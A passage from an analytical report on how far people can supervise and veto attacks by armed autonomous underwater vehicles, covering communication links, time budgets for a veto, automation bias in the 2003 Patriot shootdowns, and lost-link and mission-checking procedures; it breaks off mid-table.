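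Layers of water with different temperatures also bend sound, leaving zones that little of it reaches. A vehicle can drift into such a zone and lose contact even though nothing on board has failed. *EDA-SALSA* (Dol, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes how the sea's variability affected a defence project on underwater networks by five European countries. The team measured how sound travelled in the Oslofjord in spring 2019 and chose the same place and season for its final demonstration in 2022, hoping for similar conditions. The conditions were quite different, so the team could not compare its simulations with what happened at sea.

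The network worked in the demonstration with up to 20 ships, buoys, vehicles and seabed modems, so acoustic contact is feasible. Predicting whether it will work on a given day is harder. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) notes that engineers still have no standard model of the underwater channel for testing their designs, although Li and colleagues point out that radio engineers have long had such models. A modem's published range is therefore only weak evidence of its range in a particular strait next month.

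Makers of underwater modems also used to lack a common protocol. NATO filled part of this gap with JANUS, which all its members have recognised as a standard since 24 March 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Underwater Robots Learn a New Language, JANUS* explains that devices announce themselves at a common frequency of 11.5 kHz and can then switch to a faster or longer-range method that both support. Potter and his fellow designers kept the protocol simple so that older equipment could use it. JANUS lets otherwise incompatible machines communicate, but it does not change how water carries sound.

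JANUS is slow. *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet, a Software-defined Networking Platform* (2024) shows a received message that used a band 4,160 Hz wide and sent 160 "chips", or short tones, a second. If two chips carry one bit, the link delivers 80 bits a second. A vehicle sending a 100-kilobyte picture of a ship that might be a target would have to send 800,000 bits, which would take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, before any repeats to correct errors. At three knots, the vehicle would travel more than 15 kilometres in that time, and the ship might have gone much farther.

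An order can be far shorter than a picture. The smallest message in the European project was 128 bits, which at the same rate would take 1.6 seconds to send and another 6.7 to arrive. Over this link, an operator could order or forbid an attack in under ten seconds, but would have to wait nearly three hours for the picture on which to base that decision. A faster modem, at 3 kilobits a second, would send the picture in about four and a half minutes. Even a ten-second delay may be too long to stop an attack, depending on the weapon.

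The other remedy is to send less data. In *Above and Below*, robots at the surface and under water build a shared map by reducing sonar images to a few selected shapes. Traffic averaged between 0.95 and 3.38 kilobits a second in three test environments, which a good acoustic link could carry. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) surveys a more radical version, in which the vehicle sends the meaning of its data instead of the data. It might report "submarine, heading north" in place of a recording, and an operator who receives only that report has no way to check it.

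In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's marine research centre, start from the premise that people get few chances to intervene once an underwater mission has begun. They suggest that an onboard language model could help select the most useful information to transmit, but they would not let it control the vehicle. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*, treat delay and low bandwidth in acoustic communication as basic constraints on what underwater robots can do. Better software can make better use of a poor link, but nothing in this recent work suggests that the link itself will soon be good.

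### Light and cable

Light carries much more data than sound. Water absorbs blue-green light least, at wavelengths of 450 to 550 nanometres, and Li and colleagues put the maximum range of this light at about 100 metres, depending on how clear the water is. The delay over that distance is under a millionth of a second. Mud and plankton shorten the range, and a narrow beam has to be aimed at the receiver. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) concludes that optical links suit fast, secure exchanges between nearby platforms, while acoustic modems cover longer distances.

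A vehicle could approach a seabed station, send a day's pictures to it by light and leave. That helps people supervise the vehicle only if the station has a cable to shore or some other connection. Light alone won't let an operator on a ship 10 kilometres away supervise an attack.

A cable avoids the problem because the signal never enters the water, though the range is limited to the cable's length. Copper wire can carry commands and some data, while optical fibre can carry live high-definition video. Light in a fibre covers 10 kilometres in about 0.05 milliseconds, and the picture that took 2.8 hours to send by sound would arrive in less than a second.

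Cables have mechanical weaknesses. Li and colleagues note that they limit manoeuvring and can weigh tons. A thin fibre or torpedo wire is much lighter, but it can snag or break, and the vehicle cannot reconnect it. When it breaks, the operator loses the best link available and has only whatever link the vehicle's modem can provide, or none if it has no modem. A weapon designed to be controlled through a cable therefore still needs a rule for what it does when that connection is lost.

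### Surfacing, masts and buoys

A vehicle can also surface or raise an antenna above the water. It then regains GPS and radio, including satellite links with worldwide reach. At one megabit a second, the 100-kilobyte picture takes less than a second to send. The National Research Council thought that surfacing might be the most reliable way to navigate and communicate in very shallow water, where acoustic signals work poorly.

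A vehicle at 300 metres that climbs at half a metre a second needs ten minutes to reach the surface, and until then it can neither send its picture nor receive a reply by radio. Surfacing also interrupts its work at depth. A person ashore can't call it up by satellite, so unless sound or very low-frequency radio can reach it, the vehicle has to surface on a set schedule or when its software determines that something is worth reporting.

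A vehicle with a mast, or a small buoy on a line, can communicate without surfacing completely. The National Research Council describes a large vehicle that would release a buoy or antenna to send a short burst of data to a satellite or a drone overhead. The line limits the vehicle's depth while it transmits, and the buoy may be visible.

A separate gateway buoy can stay at the surface and translate between sound and radio, so that an operator on another continent can exchange messages with a submerged vehicle by satellite. But the underwater part of the journey is still acoustic, and it is the slowest part. In a simulation by Dol and colleagues, one status request took 27 seconds to get from a gateway buoy to a vehicle because it had to make three hops through modems on two frequency bands. Their project also demonstrated a slower method, in which a vehicle stored an image, travelled from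 one group of modems to another and delivered it there.

### Impossible links and unwanted links

Besides these physical obstacles, navies have reasons to keep a vehicle silent even when a link would work. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between whether communications are possible and whether they are desirable.

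Sound spreads in many directions. If a friendly ship can decode a modem's signal at 10 kilometres, an enemy hydrophone at the same distance can probably detect it, since detecting a signal is easier than decoding it. A vehicle at the surface is exposed to radar, cameras and radio direction finders. An enemy that knows a vehicle is there can avoid the area or hunt the vehicle, and a covert minelayer that is detected may also reveal where its minefield is. UNIDIR adds that an opponent could use each link to jam the vehicle or take it over.

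UNIDIR points out that without communication, commanders can't update an underwater vehicle's mission, check its condition or track its location, all of which matter for obeying the law and adapting to new orders. It therefore suggests that the ability to operate without communication, the greatest strategic advantage of these vehicles, may also be the greatest concern about them.

Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, modelled how a future submarine could run several underwater vehicles at once. They write that communication at longer range is possible if operators ignore the risk that an enemy will detect or intercept the sound. They expect operators to control vehicles fairly close to the submarine and to receive only occasional status updates from those farther away. Unless a wire connects the vehicle, they argue, operators will not have the continuous worldwide control that crews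 have over large aerial drones.

They also assume that a person will continuously supervise or control any vehicle that attacks with weapons. Together, these two positions would keep an armed vehicle on a wire or near its submarine during an attack. This restriction matters because much of an unmanned vehicle's appeal is that it can go where a submarine's crew would rather not.

The sender also takes most of the risk of detection, because a vehicle can listen for an order silently and reveals itself only if it replies. A navy could send the order from a distant ship or a buoy. An operator might therefore be able to broadcast "do not attack" to a silent vehicle, but without a reply would not know whether the message had arrived. Very low-frequency radio has the same limitation, and the vehicle has to come fairly close to the surface to receive it.

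When someone says that a weapon "could not" contact its operator, it matters whether contact was impossible or unwanted. At 300 metres, with no cable and no friendly modem in range, the claim may be true. If the vehicle had a working modem and orders not to use it, a person chose to give up contact for stealth, perhaps for good reasons, and could have chosen otherwise. Contact can also be both unwanted and impossible, as when a commander chooses to send a vehicle beyond acoustic range on a covert mission.

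### Four conditions of contact

For human control, the contact interval, meaning the time between two exchanges of information, is often more useful to know than the type of modem. Underwater vehicles operate in four broad conditions:

| Condition | Contact interval | What can pass | What usually breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous cable | Practically none | Live pictures and immediate commands | The cable snags, breaks or runs out |
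| Intermittent sound | Seconds to hours, often irregular | Short orders and reports, and pictures slowly | Distance, echoes, noise or an order to keep silent |
| Scheduled surfacing | Set by the mission plan | Pictures, new orders and a GPS fix, but only at the surface | Danger at the surface, bad weather or a fault |
| No contact | The rest of the mission | Nothing | It ends only if the vehicle returns or finds a link |

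A single mission can include all four. A submarine's crew might release a vehicle on a fibre, exchange short acoustic messages with it after the fibre runs out, and expect it to surface every twelve hours. If the vehicle fails to surface on time, the operator may have to wait another twelve hours without knowing whether it has sunk, is staying submerged to avoid a patrol boat, or is still carrying out its last orders.

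## When a supervisor can still stop an attack

An operator needs a working link to stop an attack, and even then the order may come too late.

### A time budget for the veto

To use a veto, an operator on the loop has to learn that an attack has begun, understand what the weapon is attacking, decide whether to stop it and get an order to the weapon. These steps happen one after another, so their delays add up:

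time to report + time to understand + time to decide + time to deliver the order < T

T is the time from the start of the attack to the last moment an order can stop it. The first and last delays depend mainly on the link, and the middle two depend on the supervisor.

The weapon's design determines how long a supervisor can still stop an attack. If a torpedo can receive orders through a wire while it runs, the supervisor can stop it almost until impact. If it can receive nothing after launch, the attack is irreversible once the torpedo leaves the tube, and the supervisor has a veto only if the vehicle announces the attack before launch.

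This example uses assumed values and does not describe a real weapon. A vehicle 10 kilometres from its operator fires a torpedo at a stationary ship 5 kilometres away. At 50 knots, or 25.7 metres a second, the torpedo arrives after about 194 seconds. It trails a wire back to the vehicle, which can pass on a stop order until just before impact. The vehicle reports the attack with either a 128-bit message or a 100-kilobyte picture, and the stop order is another 128 bits.

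| Link to the operator | Time left to understand and decide after a short report | Time left after a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 194 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Acoustic modem, 3 kilobits a second | 181 seconds | None: even an instant order arrives 86 seconds after impact |
| Acoustic modem, 80 bits a second | 178 seconds | None: even an instant order arrives 2.7 hours after impact |
| Surfacing every 12 hours | Almost always none | Almost always none |

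The speed of sound is a minor problem here, since the report and the order together spend only 13 seconds travelling through the water. With short messages, the slower modem adds only another 3 seconds. The data rate starts to matter when the operator wants to see the target. If the operator needs 60 seconds to examine a picture and decide, the largest picture that can be sent in the remaining time is about 45 kilobytes on the faster modem and 1.2 kilobytes on the slower one, roughly the size of 200 words of plain text. An operator using the slower modem therefore has time to veto the attack, but can't get a proper look at the target first.

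With scheduled surfacing, the operator would probably learn of an attack too late to stop it. If the vehicle is equally likely to fire at any point in its 12-hour cycle, the chance that it is due to surface within 194 seconds of firing is about 1 in 220. On average, the operator would learn of the attack six hours after it began.

The operator has less time when the torpedo is fired from closer range. From 1 kilometre it arrives in 39 seconds, which leaves the operator about 25 seconds even with the faster modem and a short report. Echoes may also garble the order, and an operator who waits for an acknowledgement before repeating it loses at least another 13 seconds each time.

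A designer can lengthen T by making the vehicle announce an attack before it launches. With five minutes' notice, the operator would receive the full picture at 3 kilobits a second and have about 214 seconds left. But a ship moving at 15 knots would travel 2.3 kilometres during those five minutes, and the vehicle would risk detection by transmitting for most of that time.

### Slower decisions after passive watching

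The budget includes a fixed number of seconds for understanding, but the time an operator needs depends partly on what they were doing beforehand. Human factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Automation can weaken this grasp and leave people slow to take over when the machine fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

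In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the person had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people absorb less when they watch decisions than when they make them. Other possible causes are fading skills, complacency and poorer feedback.

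The results of a laboratory navigation task suggest that an on-the-loop supervisor, whose job is mostly watching, may be slowest just after the machine has gone wrong, when the veto matters most. A navy can't use these results to work out how many seconds to add for a tired sailor watching an armed vehicle.

One proposed remedy is to leave people some of the work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people do a dynamic control task, with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. They were interested in intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Simulator work on the same idea found better performance and safety, both in normal operation and after failures. This is harder under water, because an operator who hears from a vehicle once an hour can't take much part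 in its work.

### Trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, can lead an operator to the wrong decision. It causes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow a machine's bad recommendation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. Their response rate was much lower than that of the students who relied on their instruments alone.

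Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, helps explain this. It compares responses to the same events with and without the aid, and concludes that the aid itself, rather than general complacency, caused the omission errors. On the other events, people with the aid did modestly better. This trade-off may be good in a cockpit if the aid seldom fails, but it is worse for a veto, because the supervisor is there to catch the software's mistakes.

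Professionals make these errors too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the software, but Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience therefore does not reliably protect people from automation bias.

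### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army met these problems in combat with its Patriot batteries. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts the history in *Patriot Wars*. The system's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles for which a high risk of error was tolerable. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use this mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it. Hawley objects that the mode was largely all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision.

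On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew electronically queried whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

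If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

The battery also had a poor link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. In terms of the time budget, the poor link reduced the crew's understanding of the situation, even though they needed no permission from headquarters to hold fire. US Central Command found that the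 crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The time available is somewhat uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, but the two figures may be measured from different moments.

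After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a launch. On 2 April, Patriot missiles nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in central Iraq and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same mistake. Another battery also misidentified it seconds later. The agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

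In Hawley's version, the officer at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. If this is right, the second look failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the weapon would do without a further order. An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not done so. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

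The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley counts two mistakes among the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, although two is a tiny number compared with 41,000 flights. When real targets are this rare, a large share of the software's alarms can be false even if it is almost always right.

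The Defense Science Board also called the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable, so the crews had some reason for their trust. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Michael Vane, the general who asked for Hawley's assessment, described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley diagnosed automation bias and traced it to much earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Army tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which investigators criticised as rote drills, did not cover this. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that some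 of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

This was hard to correct. A few years later, the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command post meant to give crews a better picture of the situation. Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the test.

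Automation bias alone does not explain the shootings. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, and a working identification reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack however much the crew trusted their screen. Still, the shootings fit a wider pattern. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, describes how operators have moved from active control to passive supervision.

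The supervisor of an underwater vehicle could easily end up in the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A 128-bit report that the vehicle has fired at a hostile submarine fits well within the time budget, but it gives the supervisor little more information than the missile symbol gave the Patriot crew. The report is more useful if the supervisor can compare it with independent information, such as the positions of friendly submarines.

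### One person and many vehicles

So far the operator has had one weapon to watch. Navies would like one person to handle several vehicles, and researchers in robotics estimate how many are manageable with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably when left alone, and interaction time is how much attention it then needs. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is neglect time divided by interaction time. A vehicle that searches for 30 minutes after every 5 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 6. Some versions of the formula add one for the robot the person is attending to.

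Fan-out describes an average workload, so it works best when the robots need attention at different times, but attacks may come together. If three vehicles each fire a torpedo at the same moment, as in the earlier example, and the operator needs 60 seconds for each decision, the third decision is finished after 180 seconds. With short reports, that is one second inside the limit on the faster modem and two seconds too late on the slower one. If a fourth vehicle attacked at the same moment, the last decision would come too late even over a cable.

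Neglect time can also be misleading under water. An operator may leave a vehicle alone for 12 hours only because it is submerged, which doesn't show that the vehicle can work acceptably for that long.

Landreth and Pfau modelled the trade-off for SSN(X), the US Navy's planned attack submarine. Every extra person aboard needs food, a bunk and air, so the number of operators limits how many vehicles the submarine can use. Their first model gave each vehicle its own operator, as with large armed drones in the air. The updated model adds two arrangements with more vehicles per operator:

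| Place of the operator | Vehicles per operator | Miles scanned a day with eight vehicles | Vehicle crews aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1 | 240 | 4 |
| On the loop | 3 | 659 | 4 |
| Out of the loop | 18 | 659 | 2 |

Landreth and Pfau assumed the ratios of 1, 3 and 18 as inputs to the model. They call 3 a first approximation and say that experiments might support a much larger number. They got 18 by dividing a 72-hour mission by the 4 hours needed to launch and recover each vehicle. This is in effect a fan-out calculation that counts launch and recovery as the only work and allows no time for supervising the vehicle in between.

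With one operator per vehicle, the submarine runs out of operators before it runs out of vehicles, so it scans 240 miles a day whether it carries three vehicles or eight. With three vehicles per operator, each vehicle adds about 82 miles, and a submarine with eight scans 659 miles a day, or 2.75 times as much. The number of vehicles is then the limit, so raising the ratio to 18 vehicles per operator halves the number of crews but adds no distance. A submarine with only two vehicles scans 165 miles a day under all three arrangements.

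Miles scanned measures searching, and Landreth and Pfau do not propose the higher ratios for attacks. They restrict on-the-loop operation to work that poses no hazard to people, and out-of-the-loop operation to missions without the use of force. They keep weapons engagement in the loop, with one operator per vehicle. The results therefore provide no evidence that one person could veto attacks by three armed vehicles, let alone 18.

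Landreth and Pfau expect that searching for or tracking an enemy may lead to an attack. When one of an operator's three vehicles finds a target, the operator has to give that vehicle full attention, so either a second operator takes over the other two or they carry on unsupervised.

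## What the vehicle decides while out of contact

An unsupervised vehicle still has to avoid the seabed, keep track of its position and save enough energy to return. Its software can do this by following a script, such as a list of waypoints, or by choosing among behaviours that programmers wrote in advance, such as climbing when an obstacle appears. It can also plan its own sequence of actions towards a goal.

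Clough's scale for unmanned aircraft, which Atyabi and colleagues describe, ranks these abilities in roughly the same order. At level 1 an aircraft executes a prepared plan, at level 2 it switches between prepared plans, and at levels 3 to 5 it also handles faults and unexpected events. But one vehicle can use a script for some decisions and a planner for others, so it helps to consider each decision separately.

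### Navigation without GPS

A submerged vehicle estimates its position by dead reckoning, using its last known position and its measured speed and heading since then. Errors accumulate over time. A vehicle travelling at three knots for 12 hours covers about 67 kilometres. In that time, a constant heading error of one degree would put it about 1.2 kilometres to the side of its estimated position, and an unmeasured current of 0.2 metres a second would put it 8.6 kilometres off.

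Many vehicles account for currents with a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed to measure speed over the ground. Sometimes the log can't detect the seabed, which Celi and colleagues list among the common faults in sea trials. The vehicle may then be able to measure only its speed through the water.

Software usually combines dead reckoning with any new measurements by using a filter, of which the Kalman filter is the best known. In one dimension, the correction is

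new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the old estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. If the old estimate has a typical error of 300 metres and a fix from an acoustic beacon has one of 100 metres, K is 0.9. A beacon fix 200 metres east of the estimate would therefore move the estimate 180 metres east, and the typical error would fall to about 95 metres.

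This calculation is a script, since it runs the same way every time. Traveling to get a position fix can require planning. Xu and colleagues describe planners that interrupt an exploration to revisit known places when the position becomes too uncertain, which takes some time and energy.

Position errors also weaken human orders. If a commander forbids the vehicle to enter a zone, the software can only compare the zone's boundary with the vehicle's estimated position. With an undetected error of 8.6 kilometres, the vehicle could enter the zone while its log showed compliance.

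### Obstacles, energy and faults

At three knots, a vehicle whose sonar detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead has about 32 seconds before it hits. That is usually too little time to send an operator a sonar picture by acoustic modem. Simple software therefore chooses among programmed behaviours, such as slowing, turning or climbing, and more capable software plans a path around the obstacle. Xu and colleagues point out that currents around underwater structures push a vehicle about, so small steering errors there can quickly lead to a collision.

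A vehicle can manage its energy with a simple rule, turning back when the energy left equals what the return journey needs plus a reserve. The energy needed for the return is harder to estimate, because it depends on the current. At three knots through the water, a vehicle 12 nautical miles from its pickup point needs four hours to get there in still water. Against a one-knot current it needs six hours, and so 50% more energy at the same power.

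Propulsion, the sensors, the computer and the acoustic modem share a limited power supply. Sending fewer messages saves energy, so software that manages all of the vehicle's energy use might lengthen the time between contacts unless people forbid it.

An underwater vehicle usually handles faults by comparing readings with limits and triggering a programmed response. Water in the hull might send it straight to the surface, while a broken camera might only cancel the photography. This works well when the cause of a reading is clear, but Celi and colleagues report that many faults at sea are ambiguous. For example, a sensor program might restart, the acoustic link weaken and the velocity log lose the seabed. Each problem is manageable, but together they make the navigation doubtful, and people need time to work out which came first. A vehicle out of contact has to respond before anyone has done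 so.

The consequences can be serious. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) gives the example of Autosub2, a research vehicle lost under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica.

### Replanning

A vehicle has to replan when a delay, fault or current makes its original plan impossible. In the design by MahmoudZadeh and colleagues, the vehicle's mission planner rules out tasks that are no longer feasible and then looks for the best combination of the rest. Suppose a vehicle has six hours of energy left and three areas to search. The people who planned the mission gave the areas values of 10, 7 and 6, and searching them takes five, three and three hours. The best feasible plan skips the area they valued most, because the other two are worth 13 together. They may not have expected that result, even though it follows from the values they set.

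Xu and colleagues express the general problem as a schematic formula. The software looks for the way of acting that minimises

E[J] + λ₁E[U] + λ₂E[C]

where E means the expected value, J is how far the mission falls short, U is uncertainty and C is physical cost, including energy. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine, for instance, how much energy the vehicle will spend to find out where it is. People can influence a planner they can't contact by setting these values and weights before launch. Xu and colleagues think that the weights should shift with conditions and the stage of the mission, which would make this influence less direct.

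The software may have few options. Celi and colleagues describe replanning in the field as typically a choice among a few feasible alternatives, limited by the vehicle's health, its communication windows and sea conditions.

### Classifying sounds

Propellers and machinery produce steady tones. Classification software can split a recording into its frequencies and compare them with stored acoustic signatures, the sound patterns that identify a ship or submarine. It scores each possible match and applies a label if the score passes a threshold. A neural network trained on recordings can do the same job without an explicit list of tones.

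Both methods follow a set procedure and use a threshold that people usually choose. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer submarines but labelling more fishing boats as submarines.

Noise, distance and changes to a ship's machinery can alter the pattern. Xu and colleagues warn that learned systems may be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, and that larger networks do not necessarily solve this. One safeguard is to let the system label a contact "unknown", provided someone has specified what the vehicle should do next. Often the vehicle does not need to identify a contact immediately, because it can store the recording and send a short report later.

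### How the layers fit together

Two research vehicles at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, show how designers can combine these functions. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recount in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that the school tested the first, a six-foot vehicle called Phoenix, at sea in the mid-1990s. Its software had three layers, modelled on how the Navy runs a crewed submarine. The top layer filled the commander's role and was written in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning.

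Phoenix worked, but its builders realised that they could not, in general, prove that its humanlike reasoning would carry out a given mission correctly. They found that a simpler finite-state logic, with a fixed set of mission phases and fixed rules for moving between them, was enough for the missions they planned. With the next vehicle, Aries, they could check every possible outcome and confirm that the missions did what they intended.

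Celi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with more layers. Control and safety functions keep the vehicle stable. Perception and position estimation supply information to a mission-execution layer, which runs the tasks, manages the link and contains the rules for aborting. Replanning and the operators' tools are above the mission-execution layer.

Suppose a current slows the vehicle. The position filter detects the slow progress, and an energy monitor predicts that the battery will run out too soon. The mission layer stops the existing plan, the planner drops a search area, and the control layer steers along the new route. In simulations, MahmoudZadeh and colleagues ran their mission planner and path planner in parallel, and the whole process took seconds.

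Errors can also spread from one layer to another. Xu and colleagues describe a sequence in which a wrong position leads to a bad plan, the plan requires hard manoeuvring, and the manoeuvring drains the battery and degrades the sensing, which makes the position estimate worse. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this. Designers can limit the damage by restricting learned software to adjusting a conventional controller, and by adding a monitor that switches back to conservative control. But Xu and colleagues say that rigorous stability proofs for such hybrids remain limited, and that the field lacks standard sea trials for comparing them.

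### Language models

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a language model should do in this arrangement. Celi and colleagues rule out vehicle control, and would also keep current models out of position estimation, link management and the direct execution of missions, because the models invent facts, give inconsistent answers and reason poorly about causes and the order of events. They would use the models to summarise logs, suggest likely faults and compare possible plans, with people reviewing the results.

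Xu and colleagues review systems that go further, including AquaChat, which turns inspection commands in ordinary language into motion plans and replans when events require it. They accept language models as a source of high-level goals, so long as conventional planners and controllers check that the vehicle can carry them out safely. They also note that large models use scarce power and respond slowly, and that a submerged vehicle can't depend on a remote data centre.

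The more cautious position seems right for an armed vehicle out of contact. Most of the uses that Celi and colleagues favour produce output for a person to review, and nobody can review it during the mission. A conventional controller can reject a dangerously steep dive, but it cannot detect that a language model has misunderstood the commander's goal. Celi and colleagues allow that later models may be reliable enough for more direct roles.

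### Lost-link procedures

Silence is normal under water, so a vehicle can't treat every gap in communication as an emergency. A more useful trigger is a missed appointment, such as two scheduled contacts in a row without a valid message. The lost-link procedure then determines what the vehicle does:

| Procedure | What the vehicle does | Main cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Comes up and tries radio or satellite | It stops work at depth and may reveal itself |
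| Wait | Circles or rests on the seabed until contact or a time limit | It uses time and energy, and may drift |
| Return | Goes to an agreed pickup point | It abandons its remaining tasks |
| Abort | Ends the mission at once, for example by shutting down and floating up | The navy may lose the vehicle, or an enemy may recover it |
| Continue | Carries on with its last orders | Nobody can correct orders that have become outdated |
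| Withhold fire | Keeps its weapons locked | It may miss a target that the commander wanted attacked |

Planners need to specify whether a vehicle that loses contact must withhold fire, as well as where it should go and what tasks it should perform. A vehicle on its way home could still attack something unless its orders or design prevented it.

People normally choose the procedure before launch, and the software determines when its conditions apply. Brutzman and colleagues write that a mission that may lose contact needs guidance in advance on how the vehicle should behave by default. In minehunting, crews usually have plenty of time to prepare, but their vehicles may have to solve problems without communicating. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, therefore conclude that crews and vehicles need "work agreements" that cover unexpected situations.

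Conditions can also conflict. A vehicle may have missed two contacts and be low on battery while a patrol boat waits overhead. It could surface to call for help, use the last of its energy to return, or stay down to remain hidden. Someone has to rank these aims in advance, or the vehicle will follow whatever order the software happens to contain. Under an ice shelf, the vehicle can't surface, so the planners need another procedure.

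### The Naval Postgraduate School project

The Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems project tried to write orders that a vehicle could follow, and people could trust, without constant contact. Brutzman and Blais worked at the school, and Wu worked at Raytheon, the US weapons company that funded the 2019–2020 study. They concluded that robots can correctly follow human orders, because software can check well-structured orders before launch. These checks should give commanders confidence that vehicles will do what they are told and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

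Planners using their method prepare a mission in four steps:

1. They divide the mission into phases, each with a goal, and draw a diagram of what follows each possible outcome.
2. They write the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format that both people and software can read.
3. Software converts the mission into an ontology, a formal description of its goals, constraints and vehicles and the relations between them. Other software then searches this description for contradictions and missing prerequisites.
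4. They run the mission in a simulator, correct it and repeat the checks.

A goal can end in success, failure or an exception. After a successful launch, for example, the vehicle moves to the next phase. A failed launch leads to troubleshooting, and an exception leads to a holding phase in which the vehicle awaits instructions. The researchers added the exception so that software could enforce ethical constraints during a mission, because a vehicle might be about to break a constraint even when its task was going well.

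Each phase has at most three outcomes, so an eight-phase mission without loops has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all quickly. Loops need a condition that ends them, and the researchers list several, including a deadline, low power, equipment damage and danger to friendly forces.

The constraints replace some of the supervision that a link would allow. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, gives no-fly zones, time limits and prerequisites for permission as examples. A check could flag, for example, a mission whose attack phase needs a permission that no earlier phase requests. A commander still has to read, understand and approve the mission.

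The researchers designed four increasingly difficult scenarios:

| Scenario | The vehicle's task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find and track the sailor until rescue | Staying out of the rescuers' way close to the ship |
| Lifeboat | Find a distant lifeboat, follow it and relay messages | Contact may be intermittent or fail |
| Pirate attack | Protect a merchant ship, with force if necessary | A long mission with limited fuel and ammunition |
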